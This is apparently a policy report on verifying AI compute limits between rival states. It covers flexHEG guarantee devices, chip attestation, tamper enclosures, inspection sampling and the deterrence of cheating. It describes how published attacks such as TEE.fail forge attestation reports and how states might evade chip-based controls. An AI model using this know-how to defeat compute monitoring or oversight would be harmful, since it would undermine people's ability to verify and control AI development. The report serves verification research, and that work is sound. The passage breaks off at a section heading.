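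Knowing which country a chip is in helps catch smugglers, but it helps much less with a treaty under which each state keeps most of its chips at home. Inspectors would want to know which building a chip is in, and a circle with a radius of 100 km covers over 30,000 square kilometres. To narrow the radius to one kilometre, the reply would have to arrive within ten microseconds, so the chip would have to respond very quickly and the landmark would have to be very close. The inspecting state would have to install and protect that landmark on its rival's territory. The commercial system also depends on Nvidia's servers, which China would have little reason to trust.

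### The flexHEG design

A proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine most of these functions in one device. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a set of reports on it. The overview report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor sealed together in a protective enclosure. Several AI chips could share one enclosure.

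The guarantee processor has its own key and clock, and it runs published software. It is small and fairly simple, so experts from both states could examine the whole design, which no company would allow for its best AI chip. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. There it can record or block anything that passes, and it can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Nobody then has to trust the AI chip's internal workings to know what went in and out.

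How much data the guarantee processor can access depends on its location. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated, for an H100, how much data passes through each location and how much computing power it would take to encrypt all of it.

| Position | Data passing per second | Encryption, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the AI chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11 per cent |
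| On the fast links to nearby chips | 900 gigabytes | 3 per cent |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5 per cent |

A guarantee processor placed beside the memory could track nearly every intermediate result, but the manufacturer would have to redesign the AI chip or its memory. One placed on the network connection could monitor only what the chip exchanges with other servers, but it could replace the existing network card without any change to the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this second version the most promising for outside developers.

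Almost all AI work looks like the same few kinds of arithmetic, so seeing the data isn't enough to understand the job. Petrie and Aarne would have the operator declare each step as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers and sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor would recalculate a random part of each result to check that the declared step took place. They suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip. The declarations would come to about 10 kilobytes per second for each AI chip, or a gigabyte per second in a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is too much for each device to keep a full copy, so the devices would have to summarize the declarations as they arrive.

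Petrie and colleagues call the summaries receipts. A receipt might state how many operations each of three chips contributed to a result. The guarantee processors can combine thousands of receipts into one signed statement that a model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. The inspecting state would get that statement but learn nothing about the model's design or the exact total.

The enclosure protects both processors. If somebody breaks in, a separate circuit erases the keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit may also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it. This circuit is not connected to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

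The device would accept a change to its rules only if enough of the parties listed in its memory had signed it, for example four out of six. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different numbers of signatures, with fewer for adjusting a threshold within an agreed range than for replacing the whole system. If two rivals both have to sign, either can block any change, including a fix for a security flaw, so they would need to agree in advance on how to handle urgent fixes.

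The two states would also have to choose between verification and enforcement. A verification device signs true statements about what the chip has done and leaves the response to governments. An enforcement device stops a training run that reaches the cap. Enforcement works even against a state that no longer minds getting caught, but it gives great power to whoever controls the rules, and a mistake in them could stop legitimate work. It also needs better physical protection. A verification device may only need to show signs of tampering, but an enforcement device has to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules.

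Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which a state locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and lets its rival confirm this. Dalrymple's original idea was much closer to pure enforcement. The devices would apply the rules automatically, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The overview, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Some violations depend on intentions that no chip can detect, and it would be hard to justify so much trust in a device that has never been widely used.

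For now, flexHEG is mostly a design. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype, but it relies on power measurements and falls far short of an interlock. The network-card version could be fitted to existing servers, but a sophisticated attacker might falsify what the card reads from the AI chip's memory. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading that memory directly, so Nvidia would have had to change that security feature to give the card access.

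Even a finished flexHEG device couldn't track what happens to results after they leave it. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the device can't detect whether the owner plans to fix them or exploit them. A state could also train several models separately, each within the cap, and combine them outside the device into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model, and suggest setting the limits a little lower to allow for it.

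### Why on-chip evidence is hard to secure

Baker and colleagues distinguish between evidence from features built into the AI chip and evidence from separate devices, and place flexHEG closer to the separate devices. They call the built-in features the most transparent option because these have direct access to the code and data. A power meter or a network tap records only side effects, so inspectors have to infer what the chip was doing and could be mistaken or deceived.

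The built-in features are also the hardest to secure, because the same chip runs the computation and reports on it. Manufacturers design AI chips mainly for speed, and extra protection can slow a chip down or delay its release. Security engineers prefer to keep the keys in a small part of the chip that does nothing else. Baker and colleagues found that Nvidia's AI chips instead use a processor that also does other tasks, which is more complicated and so harder to check. Similar features on other chips have also had vulnerabilities. Intel counted 55 discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust.

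An update can fix most software flaws, but a flaw in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code usually can't be removed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think states might eventually manage this, after relying at first on methods that are closer to ready.

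## What can a state laboratory do to a chip in its possession?

The inspected state keeps the chips in its own buildings and can spend as long as it likes taking them apart. If it copies a chip's keys or alters the circuits that use them, inspectors can no longer trust the chip's signed reports.

### From software flaws to ion beams

Attacks differ in the equipment they need and in how much work it takes to repeat them on the next chip.

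| Class of attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Work for each further chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Control of the machine's software, and experts to find the flaw | An ordinary computer | Almost none |
| Cheap physical interference | Access to the inside of the server | $50 to $1,000 in published attacks | Some manual work on each server |
| Fault injection and side channels | Close control or measurement of the chip while it runs | Commercially available test equipment | Many attempts or measurements |
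| Invasive work | A chip-analysis laboratory | Typically hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million | Specialist work that may destroy the chip |

Software flaws are the easiest to exploit because nobody has to touch the hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The processor derives its signing keys from that secret. AMD designed the keys so that a machine running old, flawed software could not sign as if it were running a newer version, but anyone who has the root secret can get around this.

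According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first half of the attack has not worked since a 2021 firmware update. But Shen and Qin assume that the attacker can reinstall an older version, and a machine's owner is well placed to do that. They demonstrated the full attack only on Milan. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also forged AMD attestation reports with software alone, using a different method.

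Fault injection means disturbing a chip for an instant, for example through its power supply, so that it makes a mistake such as skipping a security check. Shen and Qin mention that researchers had previously used fault injection to load unauthorized software onto AMD's security processor. A single attempt usually fails, so the attacker has to keep trying.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures something that varies with the secret data, such as power use or radio emissions, and works backwards to the secret. After researchers recovered parts of encryption keys from the processor's own power readings in one case, AMD pointed out that its newer technology has a setting to restrict access to those readings. The setting helps a cloud customer, but a state that owns the server could attach its own meter. Ansari thinks that well-funded groups without state backing could already carry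 out both kinds of attack with tools on the market. O'Gara and colleagues add that attackers now use machine learning to defeat established defences against side channels.

Invasive work means opening the chip's package, photographing its circuits with an electron microscope, and reading signals from them or changing them. The usual tool for changing circuits is a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit tiny amounts of material. Chip manufacturers need the same equipment to find faults in their own products. O'Gara and colleagues note that both instruments are getting cheaper. But the circuits are getting smaller and have more layers of metal above them. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the features of a modern AI chip are too fine for the most common ion-beam tools.

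### What $1,000 of equipment achieved

The most important public result is TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack that researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced in October 2025. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area of a processor that confidential computing relies on.

Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had come out a few weeks earlier. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* put the equipment cost at under $50 for Battering RAM and roughly $1,000 for WireTap. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to the current type, which the latest Intel and AMD server processors use.

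In all three attacks, the attacker fits a device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. An attacker who sees enough traffic can recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes this type of encryption as a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel adopted it so that servers could protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

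Chuang and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that was fully up to date and passed Intel's own checks for trustworthiness, which let them sign any report they liked.

This matters for AI chips because, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, a customer checks two signed reports together, one from the Nvidia chip and one from the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report. They didn't have to break the Nvidia chip's key, because they paired the forgery with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The checks passed even though their own workloads ran with no protection.

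A state under a treaty could similarly answer inspectors with a report from a compliant chip while another chip did forbidden work. The inspectors could limit this by requiring a separate answer from every chip in the register. But a forged report from the main processor could still hide which software was controlling the AI chip.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but a state that used it to evade a treaty would have good reason to hide it.

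### The manufacturers' replies

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel stood by its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it had never promised protection against them. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures.

This position is defensible for a cloud business, because the attacker has to install a device inside the server and a cloud company can guard its building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing, states that the security model assumes whoever hosts the hardware will not carry out invasive attacks on it, but under a treaty the host is the inspected state.

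Processors already in use still have the weakness. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, could not alter how the processor encrypts memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), published almost a year after the attack, the remedy is still to change the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's technical paper on its memory protection (Intel 2026), revised in April, lists only partial protection of secrets against physical attack and none against an attacker who replays old data. It suggests that software could vary the data each time it writes to memory, which takes up extra space.

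Some customers now check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence that the site keeps attackers away from the hardware, and proposes linking each report to a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Either method would satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards. Under a treaty, the guards would work for the state being checked, so both states would have to watch the site.

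### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Certification laboratories have a method for comparing attacks as different as these. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the testers try to break a device and give points for what it took. For smart cards and similar hardware, the main factors are:

- **Expertise:** whether the attack needs an amateur, a specialist or several specialists from different fields.
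- **Time:** how long the work takes, from under an hour to many months.
- **Equipment:** whether the tools are standard, specialized or made to order.
- **Knowledge:** whether public documents are enough or the attacker needs confidential design files.
- **Samples:** how many copies of the device the attacker uses up.

The testers score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then add the two scores. A device earns the highest rating if even the easiest successful attack scores above a set total. A high rating therefore means that the attack would be hard for someone who has to discover it first.

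Scores go out of date because an attack can become easier without any change to the processors. TEE.fail cut the cost of the equipment needed from $170,000 to $1,000, which makes the attack look much less difficult. A second problem is that a state already has most of what the points are meant to measure.

A state laboratory's greatest advantage is probably access to the chip's design files. AMD publishes nothing about how Milan protects its root secret, so Shen and Qin had to reconstruct the mechanism. A government with the blueprints could skip much of that work. Petrie and Aarne note that hardware favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and that makers of secure hardware often depend on keeping their methods secret. If the inspected state's own companies designed the chip, that secrecy hinders only the inspectors.

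The state also has plenty of chips to practise on, and it may already run chip-analysis laboratories for its intelligence services or its chip industry. Petrie adds that the state may know of unpublished weaknesses in common cryptographic methods. The state can also reach chips before they are finished, and Ansari considers a hidden change made at the factory a more serious threat than tampering with finished chips.

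Still, a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid being noticed. Moving thousands of chips through a laboratory requires trucks and technicians, and leaves servers missing for days. Any of these could expose the operation.

### Could a state do it ten thousand times?

Breaking the security of one chip in a laboratory would hardly affect a limit on computing power. In the earlier example, reaching 3 × 10^25 FLOP took about 10,000 H100s running for 90 days. Whether a state could modify that many chips is in dispute.

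Ansari accepts that a state can edit a chip's circuits, but considers it "economically implausible" to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A hardware-security researcher on an online forum estimated that a single modification would cost less than $1,000. There seems to be no published study of the cost per chip, so there is little evidence for either view.

Whether a state could practically modify chips in bulk depends on the cost and time per chip. If each modification cost $1,000, modifying 10,000 chips would cost $10 million, or about 3 per cent of the $300 million that the chips would cost at $30,000 each. If each modification cost $50,000, the total would be $500 million, and the state would do better to buy more chips and hide them. If one ion-beam machine can treat one chip a day, 30 machines would need about 11 months to treat all 10,000, which is a large project but one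 a government could carry out.

These figures assume that one edit is enough to free a chip. Petrie proposes a system of embedded off-switches that would require many more. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each of which would stop an essential operation unless it had received a recent authorization. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits alongside. If each chip needed 1,000 edits and each edit took an hour, freeing 10,000 chips would take 10 million machine-hours, or more than 1,100 machines running day and night for a year. Ansari's judgment looks sound for a chip like that.

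Nobody has built one of these circuits yet, but Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the extra circuitry needed to protect against side channels and fault injection. If every circuit has the same logical flaw, one software attack could defeat them all, so Petrie suggests using several different designs on the same chip.

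Ansari's argument also leaves out cheaper attacks. TEE.fail does not require editing circuits. A server usually holds eight AI chips, so even if a state bought a new $1,000 set of equipment for every server, covering 10,000 chips would take 1,250 sets and cost $1.25 million plus labour. If a treaty relied on today's confidential computing, a state would have no reason to use an ion beam.

### Enclosures and what they have been through

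The obvious defence is an enclosure that wipes the keys when somebody breaks in, as in the flexHEG design. Manufacturers have sold small security processors in such enclosures for decades. O'Gara and colleagues describe wire meshes that detect a break-in, and an experimental approach that fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect.

The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although somebody broke an older IBM model. Neither company reveals much about its protections, and Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear whether those protections would withstand an attack by a state.

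Sensors need power, so an attacker might wait for the battery to run out or tamper with the chip in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping chips powered during shipping. False alarms are another difficulty. If each enclosure wiped its keys by mistake once in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about three a day. The inspected state would report each loss as a malfunction, so a real break-in could go unnoticed among them.

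A different kind of enclosure needs no battery. Each enclosure leaves the factory slightly different, and a circuit can turn measurements of those differences into a key. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key. Vincent Immler, one of O'Gara's co-authors, and his colleagues described such an enclosure in 2018. Commercial chips already derive keys from variations in their own memory cells, but that doesn't protect anything around the chip.

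Petrie and Aarne point out that producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would also need active sensors once it is switched on. Losing the key would stop a chip from signing reports. To also stop it from computing, the designers would have to use the key to encrypt something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. An attacker needs only one unencrypted copy of that firmware to revive every chip. A disloyal employee could leak a copy, and a state whose own companies wrote the firmware already has one.

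O'Gara and colleagues also recommend layers of protection that check one another. If the radio sensor, the mesh and the memory each monitor the other two and can each trigger a wipe, an attacker can't study one in isolation. The attacker would use up more samples as a result, though a state that makes its own chips has plenty.

Using several security designs limits the damage from a successful attack. If the chips in a country used four designs in equal numbers, an attack on one design would expose a quarter of the chips. The security circuits could be partly reconfigurable, so that designs differ without a separate production line for each. Replacing chips every few years also helps if the new generation fixes the flaws of the old. Under a treaty, however, both states would have to examine every design. Layered and varied protections for AI chips are still research proposals and have not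 been tested against a skilled attacker.

Inspectors may not need to prevent tampering if they can detect it afterwards. Ansari argues that detection is the right standard against a state, and compares it with nuclear inspections. If 1 per cent of the chips have been edited and inspectors take 300 apart at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one edited chip. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million. Inspectors would still have to recognize the change among billions of transistors. The state can remove an eavesdropping device before they arrive, and the chip itself may show no mark, so they would have to rely on seals and cameras around the server. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think it would be hard to defeat seals across much of a data centre unnoticed.

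### Why AI chips need their own tests

Most research on physical tampering concerns smart cards and other small, low-power chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The chip consists of several pieces of silicon packed together, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the connections between them or take the pieces apart and reassemble them. Sealing a chip also makes it harder to repair, which matters to a company that runs thousands of chips.

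Existing components were built to resist weaker attackers. RAND, an American research institute, found that the security features on current AI chips don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Ansari quotes RAND's call for more research on keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary physically possesses them. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing components against the attackers a treaty would face, because breaking a component used to verify a treaty is worth far more effort than breaking one that protects a customer's data. They expect this to be difficult without help from AI chip designers. As a substitute, they suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a researcher can rearrange after manufacture.

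## How expensive must cheating be made?

Chips that carry a treaty's monitoring features (governed chips) don't have to be unbreakable. It is enough if a state that wants more computing than the treaty allows finds every way of getting it too expensive or too risky. Breaking governed chips is one way, and its cost has two parts:

cost to break N chips = F + N × v

F is the one-time cost of finding a working method, including the specialists, the laboratory and the chips ruined along the way. The cost of applying the method to each additional chip is v.

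### Breaking chips or buying them

If the state can buy ungoverned chips at $30,000 each, breaking governed ones is unattractive only if the cost of breaking each chip, v, plus its share of the fixed cost, F, exceeds $30,000. Buying 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Breaking that many costs far less if v is $1,000, but $1 billion if v is $100,000. Baker and colleagues took the $30,000 figure from a 2023 price for an H100. For newer chips, the comparison should use the price of the same amount of computing power.

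A high F, the one-time cost of finding a way to cheat, mainly deters small-scale cheating. If finding a method costs $100 million, that is $10,000 per chip for 10,000 chips but only $1,000 per chip for 100,000. To deter a state that needs a great many chips, the treaty depends on a high v, the further cost of cheating on each chip.

When many chips share a secret or a flaw, as with leaked firmware or a software bug, v falls almost to zero. The off-switches that Petrie proposes store no secret on the chip, because each circuit needs only a public key to check an authorization. But somebody has to hold the matching private key, and anyone who stole it could authorize any chip indefinitely. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each authorization and using different keys for different batches of chips. With a separate key for every 1,000 chips, unlocking 10,000 chips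 would take ten thefts, provided that the keys are stored separately.

A method that often destroys the chip is also expensive, even if each attempt is cheap. Suppose a new chip costs $30,000, and an edit costs $1,000 and ruins half the chips. Each successful edit then takes two attempts on average and ruins one chip, for a total of $32,000, which is more than the price of a new chip.

All of this assumes the state can buy ungoverned chips. If the treaty makes them scarce, the state may have to pay smugglers and build a secret data centre, which could bring the cost to $100,000 per chip. Governed chips would then have to be correspondingly harder to break. But if the state already has a warehouse full of old, unregistered chips, using them costs little more than the building and the electricity, so better security on the governed chips would achieve nothing.

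Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. That is $100,000 per chip, including each chip's share of F. The same budget would buy about 33,000 ungoverned chips at the 2023 price, so the target makes sense only where such chips are very hard to buy. Petrie's more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that attacks its chips openly, and he sets no budget for that.

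Designers can't yet show that their hardware meets any such target. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

### The covert adversary

A government might be willing to spend $1 billion on breaking chips, but it may worry more about getting caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formally defines this kind of opponent for calculations that several parties carry out together without showing one another their data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that every party would follow the rules while trying to learn what it could, or that a party might do anything at all. The first assumption is too trusting for many purposes, and protocols that are safe under the second were too slow to be practical.

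A covert adversary will break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy. Their protocols let some cheating succeed but guarantee a minimum chance of detecting it, which they call the deterrence factor. In one protocol, the first party prepares ten scrambled copies of a calculation. The second party opens nine at random to check them and uses the tenth. If the first party has tampered with one copy, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting caught.

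Aumann and Lindell also point out that the guarantee has to apply to each attempt at cheating. If somebody cheats only one time in a hundred, no protocol could catch them in more than 1 per cent of all cases.

They leave open how large the deterrence factor has to be, since that depends on what the cheater stands to gain or lose. That is where the rule in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* comes in. Cheating doesn't pay if:

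chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from cheating

If the loss is five times the gain, any chance above 20 per cent is enough.

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting bank robbers keep the money, and their strongest definition doesn't allow a caught cheater to keep the gain. A state caught after finishing a secret training run still has the trained model. If inspectors catch the state early enough to deny it the model, it gains only when it goes undetected, and the required chance of detection falls from one in five to one in six.

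### How many chips inspectors must examine

Suppose inspectors examine each chip with probability p, and recognize an altered chip with probability d when they examine it. They catch any particular altered chip with probability p × d, so it escapes with probability 1 − p × d. If they select each chip independently, all n altered chips escape with probability (1 − p × d)^n. Therefore:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

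The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposes thorough tests on a random sample of newly made devices, perhaps one in 1,000. In it, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate that inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones, assuming they recognize every altered device they examine. The table applies the same sampling rate to chips already in use and varies the recognition rate. Its last column assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

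| Recognition rate (d) | Chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips | Altered chips needed for a 20 per cent chance | Computing those chips could do in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 63 per cent | 224 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 per cent | 39 per cent | 447 | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 2,232 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 22,315 | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

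If inspectors recognize at least half of the altered chips they examine, a state that keeps its risk of detection below 20 per cent can't reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. If they recognize only a tenth, it can reach nearly three times that amount. Inspectors can make up for a low recognition rate by examining more chips, but if the rate halves, they need to examine twice as many.

Sampling is fairly cheap. Even if inspectors destroy every chip they examine, sampling one in 1,000 adds only $30 to the cost of each chip, plus the laboratory work. Inspectors can also repeat the inspection with a new random sample. If they recognise every altered chip they examine, moving from one round a year to four raises the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips from 63 to 98 per cent. If only 56 chips are altered, four rounds give a 20 per cent chance of catching at least one.

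An older formula starts from the forbidden training run instead of the altered chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips record hashes of their memory at random times. Inspectors would look for a chip that had recorded part of a forbidden run or been tampered with. If a state has 100,000 H100s, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90 per cent probability would take 771 inspections a year, or nearly eight for every 1,000 chips. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take only 60. The smaller run is harder to find because a state could complete it in a year on about 314 chips at full speed.

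### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the inspected state can't influence which chips inspectors examine. The two states can choose the chips together without either controlling the result. Each commits to a secret random number before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers, and the sum determines which serial numbers to inspect. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors check that the serial number burned into the chip matches the one they asked for.

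But the state may claim that a selected chip has broken or gone missing. Petrie and Aarne expect cheaters to tamper with a small number of devices that they can plausibly report as lost. Hardware failures provide a good excuse because they are common. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. If a state with 100,000 chips can report 1 per cent of them broken or missing without handing over the remains, it has 1,000 chips that inspectors will not examine. In a year, these could do 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

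An attack like TEE.fail may also leave the chip unmarked, whereas Shavit assumed that most physical attacks would do damage that is almost impossible to hide. If the chip is unmarked, d could be close to zero unless inspectors also watch the server.

A state would use whichever attack inspectors are least likely to recognize, so the inspectors' average success rate is a poor guide to how often they would catch it. Inspectors could test themselves by having colleagues secretly alter some chips. If they found all 20 of 20 altered chips, they could be 95 per cent confident that d was above 86 per cent, but only for the kinds of alteration their colleagues had thought of.

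### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

O'Gara and colleagues define the levels of physical protection by what attackers can afford. A tamper-resistant chip is too expensive for some attackers to alter, and no relevant attacker has the budget or ability to alter a tamper-proof one. In the two formulas, tamper resistance raises F and v, and tamper evidence raises d.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that the right level of tamper protection depends on the setting. CNAS says tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, while tamper-proofing would make inspections less necessary. Ansari asks only that tampering by states be detectable, but wants breaking a chip to cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying the rules.

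Ansari's standard for states is easier to meet than Petrie's. It is probably the right one for verifying a cap on training compute, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid leaving evidence of tampering. But it offers no protection against a state that is ready to leave. If the treaty relies on chips that switch themselves off, such a state can tamper with them openly, so the work must be too slow and expensive to be worth doing. Petrie's goal is meant to cover this case.

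Tamper evidence also gives little protection when a state needs to compromise only a few chips. Suppose the treaty requires a dangerous model to stay encrypted, so that only approved chips can run it. Aarne and Petrie note that a state may need to compromise only one device to extract the model. If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000, they have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that device. To reach 20 per cent, they would have to examine a fifth of all the chips. Once the state has extracted the model, it can run or adapt it on hidden chips, which takes far less computing than training it did. Chips that handle such models therefore need strong tamper resistance, even if tamper evidence is enough for the rest.

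### Is the penalty large enough?

The 20 per cent figure assumes that a caught cheater loses five times what it hoped to gain. No court can impose that penalty on a state, so it has to come from the other side's reaction and from damage to the cheater's reputation. If a state expects to escape punishment half the times it is caught, the required chance of detection doubles to 40 per cent. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and recognise every altered chip they sample, they reach that chance only when at least about 510 chips have been altered.

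Evidence that convinces third parties would help deter cheating. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the victim knows that somebody cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model by giving the victim a certificate to publish, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that public humiliation is such a strong deterrent that even a small chance of detection would be enough. An altered chip is weaker evidence than such a certificate, because the accused state can say that the inspectors altered it.

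Aarne and Petrie estimate the stakes with a simple game between two rival powers. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If either cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth U(W). Losing it is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, which happens with probability P(doom). The chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win is P(W|D). Cheating doesn't pay if:

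U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

They suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 10 per cent for P(doom). The agreement is then stable as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third in this example, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this cut-off as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

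One more assumption connects the game to the inspection formula. Suppose a cheater has a 50 per cent chance of winning the race if inspectors catch it early, and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. To keep the cheater's overall chance of winning below 74 per cent, inspectors need about a 40 per cent chance of catching it early, which again means about 510 altered chips. On these figures, the cheater loses only about one and a half times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping. A ratio of five to one therefore looks generous if the only penalty is the agreement's collapse.

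The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, the cheater's chance of winning has to stay below 56 per cent. Inspectors then need an 86 per cent chance of catching it early, which the same sampling rate gives them only if nearly 2,000 chips have been altered. The original values of P(doom) and U(W) are both rough judgments. Aarne and Petrie based P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, and chose U(W) as a compromise between states that always want more and states that are content with what they have. They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. Their model counts the two as equally bad, which makes cheating look less tempting than it is.

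If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state that finds a way around the limits gains a larger lead, because its rival's chips are still limited. If the method requires physical work on each chip, the lead grows slowly and the rival has time to notice. Aarne and Petrie worry more about a software flaw that would let a state remove the limits from many chips very quickly, and they think this possibility could make governments less willing to sign such an agreement.

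## Can one state trust chips made by the other?

A state that makes its own AI chips may not need to break them, because it can build in a hidden weakness, called a hardware trojan, before they leave the factory. The factory prints the same pattern on every chip, so adding a trojan costs about the same however many chips it makes. This undermines any calculation based on the cost of breaking each chip.

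### Chinese chips in Chinese data centres

China is quickly replacing foreign AI chips with its own. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would take 56 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 per cent in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23 per cent, and the foreign share would fall from 34 to 21 per cent.

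Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before. The chips are fairly weak. Together they will have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship but 88 times that of the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example of a large training run.

Some of these chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found computing silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026, and the newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei is also building its own factories. American inspectors may therefore soon face chips that Chinese companies controlled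 at every step from design to packaging.

On paper, the security features of Huawei's Ascend chips resemble Nvidia's. Huawei (2025) describes a protected area on the chip that keeps models and user data confidential during training and use. It also describes separate roots of trust in the chip and the server's main processor, and lists confidential computing across a whole cluster as future work. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a research prototype built at Huawei's Zurich laboratory on an older chip, the Ascend 910A. The prototype slowed AI work by less than 1 per cent and protected customers even from the server's owner, but customers still had to trust the chip and Huawei's signed firmware.

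The keys are a particular problem because the manufacturer installs them. Huawei's *Factory Process (Provisioning)* explains that, for one security feature of its Kunpeng servers, the company allows each device's secret keys and identity certificate to be burned in only at its own factory. That makes sense for a bank buying a server, but an American inspector could object that Huawei had a chance to copy every key. China could raise the same objection to Nvidia, which also puts keys into its chips during manufacture.

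### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

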